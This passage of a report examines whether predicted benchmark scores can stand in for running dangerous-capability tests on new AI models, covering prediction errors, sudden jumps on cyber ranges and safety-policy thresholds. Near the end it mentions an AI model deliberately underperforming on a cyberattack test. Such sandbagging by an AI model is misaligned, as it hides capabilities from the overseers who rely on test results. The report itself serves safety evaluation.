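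The last two figures are too optimistic, because the revealed scores count as predictions with zero error. Grok 3 Beta has 21 scores. With ten revealed, ten of its 21 errors are zero, so the median is the *smallest* of the 11 real errors. The distortion is weaker for models with more scores:

| Model | Known scores | Error, 1 revealed | Error, 5 revealed | Error, 10 revealed | What the last figure measures |
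|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 Beta | 21 | 9.2 | 5.7 | 0.5 | smallest of 11 hidden errors |
| GPT-5.1 | 37 | 9.9 | 5.5 | 3.1 | 9th smallest of 27 |
| GPT-5 | 67 | 14.0 | 4.7 | 4.2 | 24th smallest of 57 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79 | 9.1 | 7.0 | 5.7 | 30th smallest of 69 |

The last column assumes that BenchPress could predict every hidden score. The same pattern appears across all 27 models. With ten scores revealed, the six models with fewer than 25 known scores had median errors of 0.5 to 1.8 points, while the three with more than 60 had median errors of 4.2 to 5.7 points.

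If the errors on hidden scores were normally distributed, we could estimate the median error on those scores alone from each reported figure. For a typical model, this gives about 9.5 points with one score revealed, 6 with five and 5 with ten. By these estimates, going from five revealed scores to ten helps much less than the published figures suggest.

An error of 5 or 6 points is still fairly good. The predictions for these new models were only slightly less accurate than those for random held-out scores, which had an error of 4.6 points.

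The test was easier than the procedure above in several ways. The cut-off applied to models' release dates but apparently not to the dates of their scores, so a result published in 2026 for a 2024 model could help predict a 2025 one. The table also dates GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano to July 2025 and GPT-5 to August, although OpenAI released all three together. BenchPress could therefore use the scores of GPT-5's two smaller versions to predict GPT-5's. Zeng and Papailiopoulos had chosen the number of factors (two) and the penalty using the whole table, including the 27 target models. They also dropped hidden scores that BenchPress could not predict from the older models, probably those on the newest benchmarks.

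The revealed scores were chosen at random, so it is also uncertain how closely the test matches a developer's situation. One draw might include a mathematics contest from the same series as a hidden one, and another might consist of five coding tests. The results also cover only median errors, so they don't show how often the 90% intervals would have contained the new models' scores, or how often BenchPress predicted that a model would score below a threshold it in fact exceeded.

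### New models are not always stronger

The 27 models include small and cheap ones that were well behind the best models of their time. With one score revealed, the median error was 4.3 points for GPT-5 nano and 14.0 for GPT-5. With five revealed, the errors fell to 2.9 and 4.7. The typical error over all 27 models is therefore a poor estimate of the error for a model that sets new records.

The test also stops at GPT-5.1. It leaves out 24 other models that are no older than GPT-5.1, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, the strongest in the table. Zeng and Papailiopoulos excluded the latest releases because the fit would have used almost the whole table and the test would not have been truly historical. But a developer predicting scores for a new frontier model today would also have almost the whole table to fit on.

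The age of the training models matters too. In a separate experiment, Zeng and Papailiopoulos sorted the 84 models by date into thirds, fitted BenchPress to either the oldest or the middle third, and predicted the newest third's scores from three revealed scores per model. Predictions from the oldest third were significantly worse than those from the middle third (*p* = 0.002). The number of training models was the same in both cases, so it does not explain the difference. Part of the reason could be that the oldest models had taken fewer of the benchmarks on which newer models report scores.

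Having more old models to learn from seems to help little. With five scores revealed, the typical error was 5.0 points for the first nine of the 27 targets and 4.7 points for the last nine, which had about twice as many older models to learn from.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos say that BenchPress is not meant to predict a much stronger model's scores from weaker models alone. For that case they recommend observational scaling laws, a method Ruan and colleagues introduced in 2024. It summarises each model with a few capability measures taken from a fixed set of standard benchmarks, then fits a separate curve to predict each target from those measures. Relying on a fixed set is a problem when many scores are missing from the table. On random held-out scores, the method had a median error of 5.9 points when Zeng and Papailiopoulos built the measures from the eight most complete benchmarks, and 12.2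 when they filled in the whole table first. Neither figure measures the method's accuracy on a much stronger model.

### When every target beats every earlier model

The clearest evidence on stronger models comes from work on a slightly different problem, estimating a model's score on a benchmark from its answers to 50 of the questions. In *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025) tested 11 ways of doing this on 19 benchmarks, each with full results for at least 84 models.

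In the easy version, they picked a random three quarters of the models to learn from and used the others as targets. In the hard version, they learned from the weakest half and used the top 30% as targets, so every target was better than every model in the training data. They ran each version 100 times. These are the average errors in percentage points:

| Method | Similar targets, 50 questions | Stronger targets, 50 questions | Stronger targets, 200 questions |
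|---|---|---|---|
| Simple average of the sampled answers | 4.8 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| Average corrected with predictions (AIPW) | 3.3 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Item response model combined with clustering | 3.3 | 4.7 | 2.5 |
| Item response model | 3.5 | 5.1 | 3.0 |
| Weighted average of clustered questions | 4.9 | 5.6 | 3.4 |
| Questions and weights optimised together | 3.0 | 8.2 | 7.0 |
| Regression, best of 10,000 question samples | 2.7 | 12.8 | 11.1 |
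| Regression on clustered questions | 3.6 | 13.4 | 11.2 |
| Regression on a random sample | 2.9 | 13.6 | 11.1 |
| Low-rank matrix completion | 3.7 | 14.9 | 9.3 |
| Regression limited to a few questions | 3.6 | 16.6 | 14.6 |

(An item response model gives each AI model an ability and each question a difficulty.)

Nine of the ten alternatives beat the simple average on similar targets, but only one did on stronger targets with 50 questions. There, the method that had been most accurate on similar targets had nearly three times the error of the simple average, and the low-rank method had more than three times. Increasing the number of questions from 50 to 200 cut the simple average's error by more than half, as one would expect of random error, but the low-rank method's error was still 9.3 points, most of which must be systematic.

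One likely cause is that the weak models all failed some of the same questions. A low-rank fit then has no information about which of these a stronger model would get right, and will tend to predict that it fails them all. Shrinkage towards the weak models' average would add to the error. Both effects would make the predictions too low, which is the more dangerous error in a safety test. The published averages don't separate underestimates from overestimates, so they can't confirm this.

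Augmented inverse propensity weighting (AIPW) combines real answers with predictions much as CollabEval does, so bad predictions don't bias it in large samples. It beat the simple average on 18 of the 19 benchmarks, but its advantage shrank from 30% with similar target models to 13% with stronger ones, and to 2% with 200 questions.

Zhang and colleagues also measured how much more often each target agreed with the training models on individual questions than their overall scores would produce by chance. Nearly every method except the simple average had larger errors for targets that agreed less. Even AIPW did, because its predictions are less useful for an unusual model.

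The result does not apply directly to a table of benchmark scores. The split leaves out the 20% of models between the training set and the targets, which makes the gap larger than in most real releases, where a new model is often only a little better than the previous best. BenchPress also uses scores from several benchmarks, which could give a better estimate of a strong model's ability than 50 questions from one benchmark. In Zeng and Papailiopoulos's random tests, higher-scoring models were easier to predict, but the table included other strong models.

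In another respect, the developer's problem is harder. The targets in this experiment had all answered some questions from the benchmark, so an analyst who distrusted the predictions could fall back on the simple average. A developer who skips the sixth test has no answers to average or to use in an AIPW correction. In both problems, methods that learn from similar models probably get worse when the target is better than all of them, but the size of the errors may differ.

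### A column of zeros

Success rates on some tests jump from 0% to 100% between one model and the next. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures models' hacking skills on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that models attack. Its hardest range, Zero Energy, has stronger security than earlier ones and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that, of OpenAI's models, GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, while the two newer ones succeeded in every completed run.

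*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports 11 completed runs for GPT-6 Astra and 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. AISI had spent five months building the range, and its chief executive wrote that the institute had expected it "to hold for a lot longer". The models' cyber safeguards were off, and a configuration error gave them extra access at the start. The result may therefore overstate what they could do against the range as designed, but it is still a very large change from a model that never succeeded.

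No low-rank model could have predicted this from the Zero Energy results of earlier models. Alternating least squares sets a benchmark's weight by multiplying each observed score by that model's level, summing the products and dividing by a positive number. If every score is zero, the weight is zero, and so is the predicted score for any new model, however strong. Any additional factors would also have weights of zero. BenchPress's logit transform moves all the zeros to the same value slightly above 0%, so the column still has no pattern to learn.

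The interval would probably be misleading as well. BenchPress treats a benchmark as easier to predict when its scores are less spread out, and a column of zeros has no spread. Hiding some of the zeros to check the predictions would also show almost no error, so the prediction would look most reliable just before a model first scores above zero.

Replacing the straight-line relationship with a curve fixes only part of the problem. Take the S-shaped curve from Epoch AI's index, with a slope of 0.5, and treat the expected score as the chance of success. Three models with capabilities of 150, 155 and 160 have each failed the test ten times, and the next model has a capability of 175. Its chance of success depends almost entirely on a difficulty that the failures barely narrow down:

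| Difficulty of the test | Chance that all 30 attempts fail | Next model's chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 165 | 42% | 99% |
| 170 | 93% | 92% |
| 180 | more than 99.9% | 8% |
| 200 | almost 100% | less than 0.001% |

The failures are some evidence against a difficulty of 165, but they are almost equally likely at 170, 180 and 200. They set a rough lower limit on the difficulty, but an upper limit has to come from elsewhere, such as a prior or an expert's estimate. More failures by the same models would add little.

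Partial results are more informative. An earlier AISI range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. AISI reports that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts, and that it completed 22 steps on average. Counting completed steps could have shown whether earlier models were getting closer, even though all of them would have had zeros in a table of full solutions.

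Steady improvement can also produce a sudden jump in scores on long attacks. If all 32 steps were necessary and their chances of success were independent, a model with an 80% chance per step would finish the attack 0.08% of the time. At 90% per step it would finish 3.4% of the time, and at 99%, 72% of the time. Real steps are not independent, but the example shows how a moderate gain in reliability can let models start finishing an attack after many scores of zero.

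### Why overall indices move more smoothly

Overall progress can be steady even when scores on single tests jump. Suppose 50 tests have difficulties spaced one point apart on a capability scale. Each extra point of capability lets a model pass about one more test, so its average score rises by about 2 percentage points per point of capability, even if the change from failing to passing each test is abrupt. An index that combines many benchmarks smooths out the jumps in the same way. A slightly stronger model's general ability may therefore be predictable, and so may its scores on benchmarks where earlier models scored between, say, 20% and 80%.

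AISI has also found a fairly regular trend in hacking ability. It estimates the length of tasks that models can complete with 80% reliability, measured by how long a human expert would need. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports AISI's February 2026 estimate that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024.

But a smooth trend can still give a poor forecast. Three months earlier, AISI had estimated the doubling time at 8 months, and newer models have since exceeded the projections. Task length grows 2.8-fold in a year if it doubles every 8 months, and 5.9-fold if it doubles every 4.7 months. Forecasting for a specific range also requires placing that range on the scale, which is difficult if no model has solved it.

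Results from related tests can at least warn that a jump is possible. The security company Irregular compared GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra, two of the models that AISI tested on Zero Energy. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the average success rate on a set of complete attack scenarios rose from 27% to 59%. On FrontierCyber, which uses real software and hardware, the changes were:

| FrontierCyber level | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
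|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Gains this large would have given a developer good reason to run Zero Energy again, even though none of them was nearly as large as the jump from 0% to 100%. The Elite challenges are now in the same position as Zero Energy before GPT-6 Astra. Neither model has solved one, and GPT-6 Astra's gains at the other three levels don't show how close it is to a first success.

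## Deciding whether to rely on a prediction or run the test

Suppose a safety policy requires extra safeguards for any model that scores 70 or more on a cyberattack test, and BenchPress predicts a score of 60 for a new model. BenchPress's 90% intervals are about 27 points wide, so the interval runs from 46.5 to 73.5. That includes 70, so the model could still need the safeguards. The whole interval is below 70 only if the predicted score is under 56.5.

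### How much margin a costly miss requires

If scores fall above a 90% interval as often as below it, 5% of scores will fall above it. A developer who skips the test whenever the top of the interval is below 70 therefore accepts up to a 5% chance of releasing a model without safeguards it needed.

Whether 5% is acceptable depends on how bad a miss would be. Let *p* be the chance that the model would score 70 or more, *L* the loss from a miss and *C* the cost of running the test. Skipping the test costs *pL* on average, so it is cheaper than running the test only if

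*p* < *C*/*L*

If the test costs $5,000 and the developer judges a miss to be as bad as losing $1 million, *p* has to be below 0.5%.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos give interval widths for the 80%, 90% and 95% levels, which correspond to a 10%, 5% and 2.5% chance of a miss. Going lower requires an assumption about how often very large errors occur. The three widths closely match a Student *t* distribution with four degrees of freedom, which produces large errors more often than a normal distribution does:

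| Acceptable chance of a miss | Margin needed | Highest prediction that clears 70 | The same, if errors were normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.8 | 60 | 59 |
| 5% | 13.5 | 56 | 56 |
| 2.5% | 17.7 | 52 | 54 |
| 1% | 24 | 46 | 51 |
| 0.5% | 29 | 41 | 49 |
| 0.1% | 46 | 24 | 45 |

The prediction has to be below about 41 to keep the chance of a miss to 0.5%. The actual prediction of 60 leaves a chance of about 10%, 20 times the limit, so the developer should run the test. An analyst who assumed normal errors would have accepted any prediction up to 49.

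The margins in the bottom rows are rough estimates. At the 0.1% level, only about three of the 2,604 known scores should be far enough above their predictions to count as misses, which is too few to show reliably whether a margin of 46 points is right. A developer who needs that much certainty can't get it from this table of scores.

Overestimating the score does less harm than underestimating it, because the worst outcome is an unnecessary safeguard. If the prediction is above 83.5, the whole 90% interval is above the threshold, and the developer can add the safeguards without running the test. The developer can also add them when the interval includes the threshold, if they cost less than the test.

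### Twenty predictions at once

If a developer skips 20 tests and each has an independent 5% chance of a miss, the chance of at least one miss is

1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup> = 64%

Keeping the overall chance at 5% would require a chance of at most about 0.25% for each test. By the same *t* distribution, every prediction would then have to be about 36 points below its threshold.

The errors are unlikely to be independent. If a developer's test harness lowers all of a model's known scores, the predictions for all 20 tests will tend to be too low. Correlated errors reduce the chance of at least one miss to below 64%, but they make several misses at once more likely.

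In practice, most predictions will not be exactly at the limit. Suppose 15 of the 20 are so far below their thresholds that each has a 0.1% chance of a miss, and the other five each have a 5% chance. The chance of at least one miss is 24%. Running just those five tests reduces that chance to 1.5%, so the developer gets most of the protection of a full round of testing with a quarter of the tests. This is the best argument for using predictions, but it depends on the 0.1% figures, which are the hardest to check.

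### Which benchmarks to run when the interval is too wide

The surest way to narrow the interval is to run a random sample of the target test's questions, as in CollabEval. If the target can't be divided like this, such as a long attack on a simulated network, the developer can instead run cheaper tests related to it.

A related test helps only if it adds information that the model's other scores don't contain. Let ρ be the correlation between the related test and the target after subtracting what the known scores predict for each. Running the related test multiplies the width of the interval by roughly √(1 − ρ²). In the opening example, the interval must shrink from ± 13.5 to less than ± 10, which requires ρ above 0.67. Another mathematics test might correlate strongly with the target only because both depend on general ability, which the first five tests already measure. Its ρ would then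 be close to zero.

**Coverage and information.** A developer who wants to predict many benchmarks at once needs a rule for choosing the whole set of probes. Smola compares two kinds of rule. Coverage objectives measure how well the chosen benchmarks predict all the others. One of them, explained variance, adds up the share of each benchmark's variance that the chosen set *A* explains jointly:

Σ<sub>j</sub> *R*²(*j* | *A*)

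A simpler one, facility location, adds up each benchmark's correlation with its single best stand-in from the set, counting negative correlations as zero:

Σ<sub>j</sub> max<sub>i in A</sub> *r*<sub>ij</sub>

Information objectives come from the problem of where to place sensors. Entropy measures the joint uncertainty of the chosen scores, so the analyst keeps adding the benchmark that those already chosen predict worst. Mutual information measures how much knowing the chosen scores reduces uncertainty about the rest. It depends on the proportional reduction, so halving a tiny error counts as much as halving a large one.

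Smola illustrates the difference with three nearly identical chemistry tests, two tests only weakly related to them, a slightly noisy average of those two, and an outlier that correlates with nothing. Both coverage objectives select a chemistry test and then the average, which together represent everything except the outlier. Entropy selects a chemistry test and then the outlier. Mutual information selects the average first and, by its third pick, has added a second, redundant chemistry test.

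These are the results for five chosen benchmarks, as the share of variance explained in the other scores of models left out of the selection. Zero is as good as guessing each benchmark's average among the earlier models:

| Scores | Facility location | Explained variance | Mutual information | Entropy | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU subjects | 0.919 | 0.920 | 0.906 | 0.913 | 0.890 |
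| Nine pooled leaderboards | 0.614 | 0.593 | 0.465 | 0.503 | 0.563 |
| Early BenchPress table | 0.053 | −0.085 | −0.059 | −0.300 | 0.120 |
| *Later models only:* | | | | | |
| HELM Lite, later releases | 0.718 | 0.581 | 0.509 | 0.581 | 0.382 |
| Open LLM Leaderboard, from January 2025 | 0.736 | 0.723 | 0.706 | 0.690 | 0.655 |
| Epoch AI's data, from January 2026 | 0.441 | 0.719 | 0.359 | 0.356 | 0.410 |

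In 32 comparisons across 11 tables, facility location was never significantly worse than either information objective and was significantly better than each in 15. Smola recommended mutual information in an earlier version of the paper but has withdrawn that advice. Mutual information's apparent lead over entropy came from rounding noise that broke a tie in entropy's first step.

The early BenchPress table is the most like the developer's, but its data were too sparse for any method to do significantly better than a random choice.

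The results for later models also look better than they are. New models in Epoch AI's data score far above old ones, so a prediction can look accurate just by capturing that general rise. Smola therefore also measured errors against the new models' own average. By that measure, no method explained any of the variance for models released from January 2025, and facility location scored −0.963. The chosen benchmarks didn't help distinguish the new models from each other, only from the weaker old ones.

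Tests also differ in length. MMLU's subjects have between 100 and 1,534 questions. When the selection was limited to 1% of all the questions, subjects chosen by gain per question explained 0.836 of the variance, compared with 0.373 for facility location without adjusting for length and 0.707 for a random choice.

**The outlier may be the test to run.** Smola measures success by average accuracy over the benchmarks that nobody ran. An outlier is a poor probe by that measure because it doesn't help predict the other benchmarks. But they don't help predict it either, so if the outlier tests a dangerous skill, the developer has to run it to learn anything about that skill. Coverage objectives are the better guide to filling in a scorecard. For a safety decision, the developer should first directly run the tests that no set of probes within the budget predicts well.

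Zeng and Papailiopoulos choose BenchPress's probes one at a time. At each step, they try adding each remaining benchmark and keep the one that gives the lowest median error. The first five chosen are GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions), Humanity's Last Exam, Codeforces, MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) and ARC-AGI-1 (reasoning puzzles). These five give the median error of 3.93 points. When the probes came from a list of 25 cheap benchmarks, the same procedure gave a median error of 4.55 points.

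They also checked whether choosing benchmarks one at a time had missed a better set. Among all 142,506 sets of five from the 30 most promising benchmarks, the original five were the best. Among all 53,130 sets from the cheap list, the best had an error of 4.47 and shared only three benchmarks with their original set from that list. Many sets are evidently about equally good, so a developer can choose among them partly by price and convenience.

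However, Zeng and Papailiopoulos chose and scored the probes on the same table. A search through thousands of sets will favour some that fit the noise in that table, and checking more sets doesn't correct for this. They say that the errors are not estimates for new models, and that anyone with a different table should repeat the search. Counting each measured score as a prediction with zero error also favours benchmarks that many models have taken, whether or not they predict anything else. It would be fairer to choose the probes from older models' scores and count errors only on the unmeasured scores of newer ones.

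None of the five probes tests cyberattack skill or safety. Smola tested choosing probes without considering a group of benchmarks, then using them to predict that group. On the text-embedding tasks and the pooled leaderboards, the chosen probes did no better than random ones. On the embedding tasks, explained variance rose from 0.668 to 0.707 when the probes still came from outside the group but were chosen to predict it as well. A developer who cares about a cyberattack test should therefore choose probes by how well they predict that test, which requires scores on it from enough earlier models.

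### Whether safety tests share the common factors

A "safety test" can measure dangerous skills, such as finding software flaws, or behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests. The evidence suggests that dangerous skills follow general ability fairly closely but that refusals don't.

BenchPress's table has one column labelled Safety, from a suite of tests called OLMES. It has one of the five lowest weights on the general factor. The cyberattack test CyberGym is not among those five. The Safety column's best single predictor is the coding test HumanEval, with a correlation of 0.62, the lowest for any best predictor among the 132 benchmarks that Zeng and Papailiopoulos could compare. By the formula above, that correlation narrows an interval by only 22%. The typical benchmark's best predictor has a correlation of 0.97, which would narrow the interval by 76%.

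In September 2026, the research institute Ai2 released *BenchMIRT*, a method for estimating which abilities each question in a benchmark measures. Ai2 fitted it to the results of 100 language models on more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks, six for general reasoning and ten for safety. The method recovered two main dimensions, safety and general reasoning, without labels showing which type each question was.

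BenchPress's two factors don't separate out safety in this way, probably because of the choice of benchmarks. Ten of Ai2's 16 benchmarks were about safety, so differences in safety made up a large part of the variation. Only one of BenchPress's 133 benchmarks is about safety, so a safety factor would barely improve a two-factor fit and will be left out.

Not every benchmark in Ai2's safety group followed the safety dimension:

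- **WMDP**, which tests dangerous knowledge of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, followed general reasoning more than safety. Stronger models got lower scores, because refusing or failing to give the dangerous answer counts as success.
- **BBQ**, a test of social bias, also followed reasoning more closely, since many of its questions require careful reading.
- **WildJailbreak** split in two. Its harmful prompts followed safety, while the harmless ones, which check for excessive refusals, followed reasoning.
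- **HarmBench**, which tests whether models comply with harmful requests, mostly followed safety, but its questions about copyrighted text did so much less.

The WMDP result gives some support to predicting dangerous knowledge from general ability. But under this scoring, a model that has the knowledge and refuses to answer gets the same score as one that lacks it. A low prediction of dangerous knowledge is therefore reassuring only if it is based on scores from models tested with their refusals removed.

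Predicting one refusal test from another may not be easy either. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) describes safety benchmarks as covering different kinds of harm rather than one shared competence. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) reports that one factor does not adequately describe even HarmBench alone, though its analysis could not establish what the further factors represent. However, *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) cites earlier findings that some safety evaluations are redundant. A developer could reasonably try to predict a refusal score from similar refusal tests, but not from mathematics and coding tests.

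Even for dangerous skills, the link with general ability might not last. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) treats the reason benchmark scores correlate as an open question. The scores might reflect a real underlying ability, or companies might work separately on many domains and make sure each release improves in all of them. In the second case, a developer who adds a lot of training on hacking, or removes hacking from the training data, would break the correlation that the prediction depends on.

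### When an accurate prediction is still misleading

Even if the prediction of 60 is exactly right, the developer still has to decide what that score means for a model in use. Epoch AI describes "benchmaxxing", in which developers push benchmark scores up while the abilities behind them lag. A low-rank fit would carry that inflation into its predictions, making the model look more capable than it is.

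Underestimating what a model can do is more dangerous than overestimating it. Epoch AI points out that tests before release don't set an upper limit on capability if a model can improve at a task through repeated attempts. In its own experiment, models that repeatedly played a long strategy game improved little or not at all. That is mildly reassuring, but it is only one game, and a predicted score wouldn't show whether a later model could improve this way.

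A predicted score also comes without the details of a test run. Evaluators who run a cyberattack test can see which steps the model completed, whether it refused, and whether the test software failed. If a model scores 60 because the software crashed on a third of the tasks, it is more dangerous than its score suggests, and evaluators could learn this from the run but not from a prediction.

### What safety frameworks require

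A developer's safety policy may determine whether it can use a prediction at all. Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework in September 2023. It defined capability levels and the protections each required, much like the threshold in the opening example. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* counts 11 other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks.

An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* divided capability assessment into a preliminary assessment, a comprehensive assessment and a decision. Predictions would fit best in a preliminary stage, where they could help developers decide which full tests a model needs. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July 2026, has a chapter on the contents, publication and external review of risk reports. A developer that uses a predicted score in such a report should label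 it as predicted and give the interval and the evidence for its coverage, so that reviewers don't mistake the score for a test result.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have frameworks of their own, which may treat inferred results differently. Before replacing a test with a prediction, a developer should check the current text of its framework for the following:

- whether the threshold refers to a result on the model itself or to a judgement based on all the evidence
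- whether results from an earlier model still count, and how much stronger the new model can be before they expire
- who has to approve an inferred result, and whether outside reviewers will see how the developer reached it

A rule about earlier models is easier to defend when the new model is weaker than they are. If a developer has tested its largest model and found it well below the threshold, a smaller version that scores lower on every related test is probably below it too. Specialised training could still make the smaller model better at one skill, so the developer should confirm that it had no such training.

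### Adding tests and removing tests

Predictions are useful because testing time is limited. Developers run the same benchmarks many times while training a model, and most of those runs have no bearing on safety. Predictions are good enough to replace many of them. When two models' true scores on a benchmark differed by at least 5 points, BenchPress ranked the models correctly 92.1% of the time. Across all pairs with different scores, it was correct 83.8% of the time. A team that saves a week by not rerunning routine tests can spend it on a cyberattack evaluation that needs human experts.

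The objection is that predictions are least reliable for models stronger than any in the table and for new or private tests with few earlier scores, which are the cases where errors matter most.

Both points are right, but they apply to different uses of a prediction. If a developer uses a prediction to add a test or run it sooner, an error wastes some effort at worst. Using one to cancel a test is riskier, because the developer could release a dangerous model if the prediction is wrong. A high predicted score on a dangerous skill is therefore a good reason to test early, even if the interval is wide, but a low one is a poor reason to skip the test.

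Predictions can also help to check scores that a developer has already reported. A cyberattack score far below its prediction might come from refusals, a broken harness or a model that deliberately underperformed. A score far above it might mean that the model had seen the questions or had specialised training. A model has 31 scores on average, and about three of them will fall outside their 90% intervals by chance, so an odd score is a reason to rerun the test, not evidence of wrongdoing. If answers to individual questions are available, the person-fit statistics in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* allow a finer check by measuring how unusual a model's pattern of answers is for its estimated ability.

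| Use of the prediction | Evidence it needs | Cost of an error |
|---|---|---|
| Skipping a routine test | Small errors on that benchmark for recent models, a similar model in the table, and occasional runs of skipped tests as a check | A wrong number in a scorecard |
| Ordering tests | Proof that predictions with a high estimated risk really do have larger errors, and a rule that every test with a safety threshold still takes place | An important test happens later than it should |
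| Flagging an odd reported score | A prediction made without using that score, an interval with tested coverage, and a count of how many flags to expect by chance | An unnecessary rerun, or a false score that nobody questions |
| Clearing a model for release | Direct results on the target test, or on a random sample of its questions, with refusals removed and good tools; a prediction can support these results but not replace them | A dangerous model without the safeguards it needs |
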